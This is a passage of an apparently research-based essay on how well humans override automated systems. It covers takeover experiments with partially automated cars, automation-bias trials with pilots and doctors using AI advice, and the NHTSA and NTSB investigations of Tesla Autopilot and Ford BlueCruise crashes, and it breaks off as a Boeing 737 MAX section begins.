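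Lack of time does not fully explain these crashes. The object had already been visible for about three seconds as the car came over a crest, some 11 seconds before the car reached it. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered, and about a third never put their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

The timing of the responses supports this explanation. After the test, participants rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same moment, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. All 21 crashes happened to high-trust drivers, who made up 46 of the 76 participants.

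Pipkorn and colleagues caution that this is only an association. Participants rated their trust after hitting or missing the object, and someone who has just driven into a garbage bag may be more inclined to say they had relied on the car. Attention also contributed somewhat. Most of those who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road during the preceding half hour, even though they were looking when it mattered.

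The experiment separates the first two steps of an override, noticing a problem and judging it correctly. Car makers can check the first step with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or a sensor that detects hands on the wheel. Neither shows whether the driver has understood that the car will not brake. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference in this test. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. Pipkorn and colleagues think the requirement might still help in other situations, for example if the car suddenly steers the wrong way and the driver instinctively resists.

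Training did not solve the problem in an American experiment either. For NHTSA, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, gave 96 people training that made a car's automation sound either more or less capable. The participants drove the car on public roads and then on a test track, where it either drifted out of its lane or came up behind a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view. People who expected more of the automation took their hands off the wheel more often, but the training had no measurable effect on how quickly they responded to the surprise. Several drivers never braked for the slow vehicle and let the cruise control slow the car. The surprise had more effect than the training, and afterwards people watched the road and kept their hands on the wheel more.

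Drivers do much better when the car can alert them that they are needed. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a second test-track experiment, in which participants did not have to supervise the car. The car issued a request to take over shortly before the hazard came into view. All of the participants took over, none crashed, and they drove about as well as people who had been driving manually throughout. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that the request caused the better results. But drivers can learn from a request that the car will not handle the situation, which the drivers who crashed in the other experiment had not understood.

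A car can request a takeover only if it detects that it needs help, so takeover times measured from a request are very weak evidence of how drivers handle failures the car does not detect. A driver who responds to a buzzer in two seconds may still fail to intervene when the car heads for a garbage bag without warning.

The override in Victor and colleagues' test was real. The car would have hit the object every time without a driver, and 55 of the 76 drivers avoided it. But supervising a car is less safe than driving it attentively. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, people began to brake or steer significantly later when supervising partial automation than when driving by hand, and they came closer to a collision. Most anticipated hazards when driving by hand but tended to wait and react when supervising.

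### How much time is enough

Researchers have often tested giving drivers seven seconds to take back control. In 2015, a review of 11 studies concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least that long, and two years later another review suggested ten seconds. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) doubt that seven seconds is generally enough. They cite one experiment in which drivers given seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds.

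Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long this particular driver will need in this particular situation, and then add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the experiments compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds. The recommended budgets included an average buffer of 6 seconds to give drivers time to complete the manoeuvre and to allow for errors in the prediction. Drivers would then need about 8.65 seconds in total, more than three times the average takeover time.

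Even this may be an underestimate, because an experiment that compares four seconds with seven can show that seven is better, but not whether ten would be better still. In eight of the 11 experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended time budget is at least as long as the longest one tested.

Warning drivers too early may also be a problem, because those who see nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that results improve as the time budget grows, then decline slowly once it is longer than necessary, and they suggest experiments to test this. The evidence for the decline is mixed. In one study, researchers tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and settled on 10 as safe and efficient, while another study found that elderly people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

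The newer research confirms that drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time to do it, and that their times vary too much for one fixed time budget to suit everyone. Zhang and colleagues found that surrounding traffic slows drivers down and urgency speeds them up, but Sekadakis's analysis found the opposite for both. It also found that takeover time rises with age, by about a second for every 30 years. Some of the differences between the reviews may arise because Sekadakis's analysis compares separate experiments, in which urgency, traffic and time budget tend to vary together. Sekadakis also notes that researchers define takeover measures inconsistently and often leave out data. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons within single experiments are stronger evidence for the effect of having more time, but they had only a handful of such comparisons for traffic, so its effect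 remains an open question.

How much warning a driver gets also depends on how far ahead the car can detect a problem. At 120 km/h, a car must detect an obstacle 333 metres away to give ten seconds' warning. If its sensors recognise the obstacle only at 200 metres, the driver gets at most six seconds, however attentive they are. The car can more easily give early warning of events marked on its map, such as the end of a motorway. Pipkorn describes a draft UN regulation based on the assumption that conditionally automated cars could give more than ten seconds' notice even of unplanned events.

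### Months of ordinary use

Experiments usually last a few hours at most, but people own cars for years. In the test with the garbage bag, 46 of 76 people reported high trust in the car after half an hour of faultless driving. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, trust increased over the session, even though the car had failed halfway through. Trust might be higher still after six months without a failure, but these experiments cannot show how much higher or how many more people would crash.

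Everyday experience could also make drivers better at taking over. If a conditionally automated car hands back control at the end of every motorway trip, its owner practises almost daily. That practice might make them quicker in an emergency, or it might lead them to assume that takeover requests are never urgent. The owner of a partially automated car that almost never fails gets no such practice, so Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies most directly to them.

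Participants in an experiment also know that someone is watching them. On the test track, a researcher sat in the back seat, and participants may well have guessed that something was going to happen. In everyday driving, hazards are unplanned, and the driver may be tired, late or arguing with a passenger. Being observed probably makes people more careful than usual, while knowing that the obstacle is a balloon may make them less careful. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out.

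Measuring the same thing in ordinary traffic would take a great deal of driving. Suppose that a partially automated car meets an obstacle it cannot handle once every 50,000 kilometres. Researchers would have to record 3.8 million kilometres of driving to observe 76 such events, the number observed on the test track. They would also have to find the cases in which the driver calmly steered around the obstacle, because crash records do not include them.

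## Experiments on people checking automated advice and decisions

A driver may have only seconds to take over, but a doctor reading an AI's suggestion usually has minutes and can reject it with a click. In most experiments on such reviewers, there is also no penalty for disagreeing with the software. These conditions remove most of the difficulty from three of the five steps of an override: being free to act, acting in time and having the act take effect. When reviewers still let errors through, they probably did not notice the problem or misjudged it.

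Researchers usually take cases with a known right answer, make the software give a wrong answer in some of them, and count how often people accept it. This is hard to count outside the laboratory because often nobody learns which outputs were wrong.

### Early experiments on simulated flights

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse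 at catching missed malfunctions than those with the varying one.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the routine was. They could evidently do the job, but paid less attention when they also had to steer and manage fuel. An employer who gives a supervisor other work to fill quiet hours may create the same problem.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on what people do when an automated aid misses an event or gives wrong advice. The details here come from Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and responded whenever a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce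 six and gave a wrong recommendation for six others. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations, although the correct readings were on the same screen. All but one followed at least one wrong recommendation.

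On average, these students believed the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So people can show automation bias without overestimating a system's accuracy, accepting its advice in a particular case even if they doubt the system in general.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with the aid got 83.0 right and those without it got 71.9. On the 12 that the aid got wrong, they got 5.6 and 11.8 right, respectively. If the students had reacted in the same way to a worse aid, it would still have helped them as long as it was wrong less than about 20% of the time. An aid can therefore improve results even when its users are bad at catching its mistakes.

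Professional pilots made similar errors. In an experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots on simulated flights saw a false message that an engine was on fire. Although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a real fire, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

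Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this research concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and beginners. They found that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. They also described people who followed the advice even after looking at evidence that contradicted it, much like the drivers who watched their car approach a garbage bag.

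### Doctors and an AI that stops working

Medical evidence is often harder to read than a gauge, so a doctor who disagrees with an AI may reasonably wonder which of them is wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students would notice that an AI was breaking down. The participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal.

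The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but had actually scripted its recommendations. These were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so the participants rejected 58% of its wrong recommendations, which is far from a nominal override. But they would have done better without the AI. Half of the participants had to answer before seeing the recommendation, and these first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse.

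After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed this. Most participants therefore rejected some of the AI's errors without realising that the AI was failing. A doctor who does not realise this has to catch every error separately instead of switching the AI off or reporting it.

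Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants failed one or the other of these standards in every block. In the first block, they scored below the 90% that the AI would have scored alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct recommendations, between 10% and 21% of them depending on how often they caught its one error. In the later blocks, they beat the failing AI but did worse than unaided participants.

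The experiment compressed a breakdown into 40 recordings. A real system might get worse over months, or fail only for some patients, which would probably be harder to notice. But a real doctor can examine the patient and look at other test results. The total failure and the mismatched picture occurred together in the last block, so the results cannot show which affected the participants more.

### More trials with wrong advice

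An earlier study of mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

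| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares correct advice with incorrect advice, but it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from correct suggestions helping them rather than incorrect ones misleading them.

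The same limitation applies to the main chatbot trial, the 2025 study *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Since the errors affected only half of their cases, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the average loss.

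Experiments that include a group without AI advice confirm that wrong advice can do harm. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people made decisions about teaching. On questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none. When the AI gave its answer without explanation, tutors got 66% of these questions wrong and lay people 75.5%.

Some people who agree with a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised study, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations with its help (57%) and in 19 of 47 without it (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect.

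Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one among dozens. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 difficult questions, 76 of which the AI had answered incorrectly. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

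Wrong advice can even affect what people learn from the results of following it. In the first experiment of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the doctors gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them. Their attitudes to AI and their opinions of its reliability made no difference. It is difficult for supervisors to learn to spot errors by seeing how cases turn out, as they are supposed to, if the AI influences both the treatment and how they interpret its effects.

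In many of these experiments, the AI was wrong in at least a quarter of cases, because researchers need enough errors to analyze. A system in everyday use may be wrong much less often. People tend to miss rare targets, so its reviewers might catch a smaller share of its errors.

Evidence from actual clinics is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial published in 2026, compared doctors' notes from consultations assisted by a chatbot with notes from consultations without one. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors were not just copying the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors in those assessments. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as a doctor would have, heavy reliance on it might barely show in the notes.

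### Rejecting correct advice

People also ignore advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases either with the usual reference materials alone or with a language model as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review that discusses the trial, gives a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. It is unclear how often the doctors overrode correct advice, because a doctor who asked the model the wrong question may never have seen the correct answer.

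*Algorithm aversion* is psychologists' term for the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Those experts may also be better at resisting bad advice, as the very experienced radiologists were in Dratsch's study. These radiologists were also the most accurate when the suggestion was correct, so they did not resist wrong suggestions at the expense of right ones.

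The same person may trust a system too much at one time and too little at another. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, covers studies in which clinicians accepted wrong recommendations and others in which they dismissed alerts. In some studies, clinicians lost much of their trust after seeing the system make an error, even though it was performing as well as expected. A reviewer who has just caught a mistake may therefore start rejecting correct outputs.

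Whether overrides improve accuracy depends on how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. Their final decisions were therefore right only about 64% of the time (75 − 20.8 + 9.7), compared with 75% for the AI alone.

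These participants corrected 39% of the wrong advice and overturned 28% of the correct advice. By the earlier formula, they would have made fewer errors than the AI only if it had been wrong more than about 42% of the time. They intervened often, so a manager counting overrides might have thought the oversight was working.

Reviewers do not always lower accuracy. In the heart-sound experiment, participants did better than the AI in the three blocks where it was wrong at least 40% of the time. But a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics also cites, found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

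### Making people judge first

Designers have tried several ways to make reviewers more careful. The most direct is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, designing the task so that people have to think before they can accept the advice. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Reversing the order should therefore help.

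*AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single, separate decisions. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing methods reduced bias from the AI's recommendations.

In the heart-sound experiment, judging first did not improve accuracy overall and may have lowered it at the end. When the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, the size of this gap is very uncertain.

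Participants' loss of confidence may explain why forcing them to judge first did not help. As the AI got worse, people who judged first became less confident in their own first answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy had impressed participants, who doubted themselves when the AI disagreed. Judging first gave them an independent opinion, but they then abandoned it. A hospital could instead record doctors' first answers and send every disagreement with the AI to a second doctor, but this experiment did not test that.

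*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares several versions of cognitive forcing in AI-assisted writing, where participants had to find errors in an AI's plans and drafts. Most differences in how often participants missed errors were not statistically significant.

### Explanations

Having the AI give its reasons may not help reviewers spot a bad argument, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect answers. Clickable sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones.

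Sources may work better because they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For example, if an AI claims that a contract allows early termination and quotes the clause, a lawyer can check this in a minute, but if it explains why a shadow on a scan is harmless, the radiologist still has to examine the scan. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, also notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

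An explanation can also improve accuracy without helping people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, some participants saw only an overall recommendation. Others also saw a separate recommendation for each type of data, with explanations.

| | Overall recommendation only | With separate recommendations and explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
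| Correct advice overridden | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Final decisions correct | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The additional information raised accuracy by five points, but only because people agreed with the AI more often. They overrode its advice less often both when it was correct and when it was wrong. Agreeing more often raised accuracy because the AI was right three times out of four. If the AI had been wrong half of the time and people had behaved the same way, both groups would have been right about 56% of the time. A company that tested the two screens with a good AI would choose the one with the additional information, and its reviewers would then catch fewer errors if the AI got worse.

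### Training and warnings

The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, but planted errors still lowered their scores substantially. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Skill at the task may protect people better than general knowledge about AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, found that misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant breast cases. Trainees who had completed a rotation in breast imaging were as accurate with misleading output as with correct output. The study did not assign trainees to these groups at random, and those who had completed the rotation also had more experience in other ways. But the result fits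 Dratsch's study, in which experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions. It also makes Bainbridge's argument about fading skills more worrying, because reviewers who stop practising may lose their protection against wrong advice.

Warning people takes much less effort than training them. In one experiment in the 2026 study *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who received a warning reported detecting errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. The study concludes that a warning reduces how much of the AI's bias people pick up. However, a general warning does not identify which outputs to distrust. Skitka's students also knew that their aid could be wrong, and they followed most of its wrong recommendations.

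Users' opinions are also an unreliable measure of how well a remedy works. In the same experiment on warnings, people who accepted more of the biased advice tended to rate the AI as more helpful, so a hospital that surveyed its staff might get the best ratings from those who checked the AI least.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms in the ways governments expect. Newer trials support this conclusion, since reviewers often catch a third to a half of errors but miss too many to be the main safeguard against a dangerous one. Green argues that government agencies should have to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they use it. That evidence would have to come from the task in question, because having reviewers judge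 a case before seeing the algorithm's advice has helped in some experiments and failed in others, as has giving them explanations.

### Better results without better checking

AI can still make human decisions better overall, and the strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026), radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The AI group had no more false alarms than the comparison group. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

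The trial involved real patients in an ordinary screening programme, and the AI made errors at its natural rate, so it avoids the main weaknesses of experiments with planted errors. But it tested how well radiologists and AI perform together, not whether the radiologists could override the AI when it was wrong. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read them. The radiologists may have found more cancers simply because the AI pointed to tumours they would have overlooked.

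The overall detection rate doesn't measure how often radiologists find cancers that the AI missed. Suppose that 1,000 women have cancer and the AI marks 780 of the tumours. The radiologists confirm all of these and find 25 of the 220 it missed. Now suppose that a weaker AI marks only 600, and that the radiologists confirm all of these and find 205 of the 400 it missed. Both groups detect 805 cancers, or 80.5%, but the first finds 11% of the cancers its AI missed and the second finds 51%. To tell the groups apart, researchers would have to look separately at the cases that the AI got wrong.

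In colonoscopy, software highlights possible polyps and the doctor decides what to do about them. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which doctors found more polyps with AI than without it. However, Medical Economics reports signs that doctors who perform colonoscopies become less proficient after working with AI. A clinic could therefore find more polyps every year while its doctors became less able to spot the ones the software misses.

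## Accident records from roads, aircraft and trading

Accident investigators study unplanned failures, whereas researchers running an experiment decide when the system fails. Investigators can often reconstruct what the person in charge could see, how long they had to act and what they did. But they mostly look at cases that ended badly, so their records are a poor guide to how often a human override works.

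### Crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, controls the car's speed and uses a component called Autosteer to keep it in its lane. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency excluded 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot turned out to be off. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary of the investigation, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path in 211 of the remaining 467 crashes. In 145 the car lost its grip on a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident.

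For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could work out how long before the impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---:|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, about twice the average takeover time in the simulator studies. Investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second, and in 78% the driver did not steer or steered only in the last second. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

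These drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged in driving, so the car's checks did not establish that anyone was watching the road. A manufacturer that relied on those checks could honestly but wrongly report that its drivers were supervising the car.

Autopilot also made it awkward for drivers to adjust the steering by hand. The steering wheel resisted, and a firm enough turn switched Autosteer off. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

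The cruise control stayed on when Autosteer went off, so the car kept its speed, and a driver who had nudged the wheel without meaning to take over might not realise that the car was no longer steering itself. NHTSA analysed 55 such crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering had cancelled Autosteer. The override took effect immediately in these cases, but the driver apparently did not know that it had.

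In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot, about two million in the United States, to improve the warnings and make it clearer which features were on. Tesla accepted in its filing that the existing controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem.

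### The drivers who did not crash

The 82% figure for late reactions covers only Autopilot drivers who crashed. Drivers who saw the hazard and braked in time had no crash to be reported to NHTSA, so the figure does not show what share of all Autopilot drivers react too late.

A crash file from the test-track experiment with the garbage bag would include the 21 drivers who hit the object but not the 55 who avoided it, so a reader would see only drivers who had failed.

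NHTSA's count of 211 frontal collisions is compatible with almost any success rate for driver override, because it leaves out the hazards that drivers avoided. If drivers met 422 hazards that the car could not handle, they avoided half of them, and the override would be poor. If they met 211,000, they avoided 99.9%, and it would be excellent.

Even the count of crashes is incomplete. Tesla's cars report mainly crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only if the antenna survives and there is a mobile signal. NHTSA notes that only 18% of the crashes that US police record set off an airbag. Partly for this reason, it did not judge Autopilot by simply comparing the number of reports for each manufacturer.

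The file is better evidence of why these crashes happened. More than half of the hazards were visible for at least five seconds, which points to inattention more than to lack of time. Attentive drivers would have avoided most of the hazards that were visible for a long time, leaving mostly crashes with sudden hazards. One crash by an inattentive driver who had passed the car's checks is enough to prove that the checks can fail, but measuring how often they fail requires other data.

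### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not write the rules, examined how such a check can fail. The report covers two Ford Mustang Mach-Es that hit stationary cars at night in early 2024, killing three people in those cars. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera checks where they are looking. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered before the impact.

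In San Antonio, Texas, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit motorway. A Ford approached at 120 km/h, and its driver had a clear line of sight for the last 400 metres, or about 12 seconds. In the final five seconds, he looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring software rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

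The software issued its first alert only after a driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole journey without triggering an alert. Their eyes would be off the road 96% of the time. At 120 km/h, the car would travel about 160 metres between glances.

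The driver in Philadelphia was going 117 km/h through roadworks with a 72 km/h limit. She had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The NTSB found that the camera could not tell whether someone was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

The cars offered little protection against this hazard. Ford designed its cruise control so that, above about 105 km/h, it does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford's reason is that the sensors sometimes mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking hard for one of these could cause a crash. Emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation to recognise a stationary car reliably enough at such speeds in the dark.

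At motorway speed at night, the driver was almost the only safeguard against hitting a stopped car. The owner's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but does not specifically mention that above 105 km/h the cruise control will not slow for stationary vehicles. A driver whose car has braked smoothly behind moving traffic for months has little reason to suspect this limit.

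Drivers could also turn off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise, although the San Antonio driver had not done so. They could set the cruise control up to 32 km/h above the speed limit, or use a version of it that ignored the limit. The NTSB concluded that if the Ford in Philadelphia had kept to the limit, its safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

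The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and attributed it partly to overreliance on the automation. It listed the limits of Ford's system as contributing factors. Other motorists had just avoided the same stationary cars, so it was possible to avoid them. The motorist in San Antonio did so without crashing, but the one in Philadelphia swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers.

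In letters sent that April, NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its driver monitoring add up short distractions over time and recognise a phone held in the driver's line of sight. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding more strictly. It wants NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, data recording and automatic crash reports in all new partially automated cars. Better monitoring would help drivers notice hazards, lower speeds would give them more time to react, and reliable braking would make their reactions less critical.

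The request for automatic reports arose because Ford did not learn of the San Antonio crash until two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an online forum that Ford's staff happened to monitor.

### Do partially automated cars crash less?

Accident records omit the hazards that drivers handled without a crash. One way to account for them is to compare the crash rate per mile with and without partial automation, since each hazard a driver handles keeps that rate down.

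*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) examines crash rates for Nissan Rogues and BMWs, using police records from 17 US states and estimates of the distance driven. The Nissan results look impressive at first. According to a summary by IIHS (2024), the insurers' research institute where Cicchino works, cars with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than cars without any such features. The reduction was 54% for cars that also had cruise control that keeps its distance, and 62% for cars that had partial automation as well.

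But Cicchino found the same advantage on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where people rarely use partial automation, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the difference. Headlights are one possible explanation, because the gap was widest in the dark and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have the better headlights. Among the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to how often cars drifted out of their lane and crashed.

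The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, also found no additional benefit from partial automation in insurance claims for the same models. An earlier HLDI bulletin had concluded that Nissan's system was preventing crashes, so the evidence of a benefit has weakened as researchers have looked more closely. Cicchino also cites a study of General Motors cars that found no meaningful difference, and a reanalysis of Tesla's comparison of crash rates with and without Autopilot. The gap between Tesla's two rates narrowed after adjusting for the fact that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which are safer per kilometre anyway.

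These studies do not show that partial automation is harmless, because nobody knew whether it was on when a car crashed. Suppose drivers use it for 20% of their motorway driving and it makes a crash 30% more likely while it is on. The car's overall crash rate on motorways would rise by only 6%, and a study could easily miss an increase or decrease of that size. The cars were also 2013 to 2019 models that required hands on the wheel, so the results may not apply to BlueCruise.

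Still, the crash rates provide context for the NHTSA file. Partially automated cars regularly meet situations they cannot handle, so crash rates should have risen noticeably if drivers used the systems a lot and usually failed to step in. More likely, drivers deal with most of these situations and occasionally miss one they would have caught if they had been driving themselves. The studies cannot isolate the driver's contribution, though, because they compare two kinds of car that both have a driver.

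Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles, so the person drives and the computer monitors for the rare moment when the person fails to brake. In the Nissans, this arrangement was associated with roughly half as many rear-end crashes. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since a computer can monitor for years without becoming less attentive. An automated car can also be made safe without a supervising driver. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* concerns a taxi service whose cars drive themselves without human supervision, under set conditions.

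### The Boeing 737 MAX

Car makers tell drivers in general terms to watch the road. Aircraft manufacturers have to be more precise because they must show regulators what will happen if a system fails, which can involve assuming how quickly the pilots will respond.

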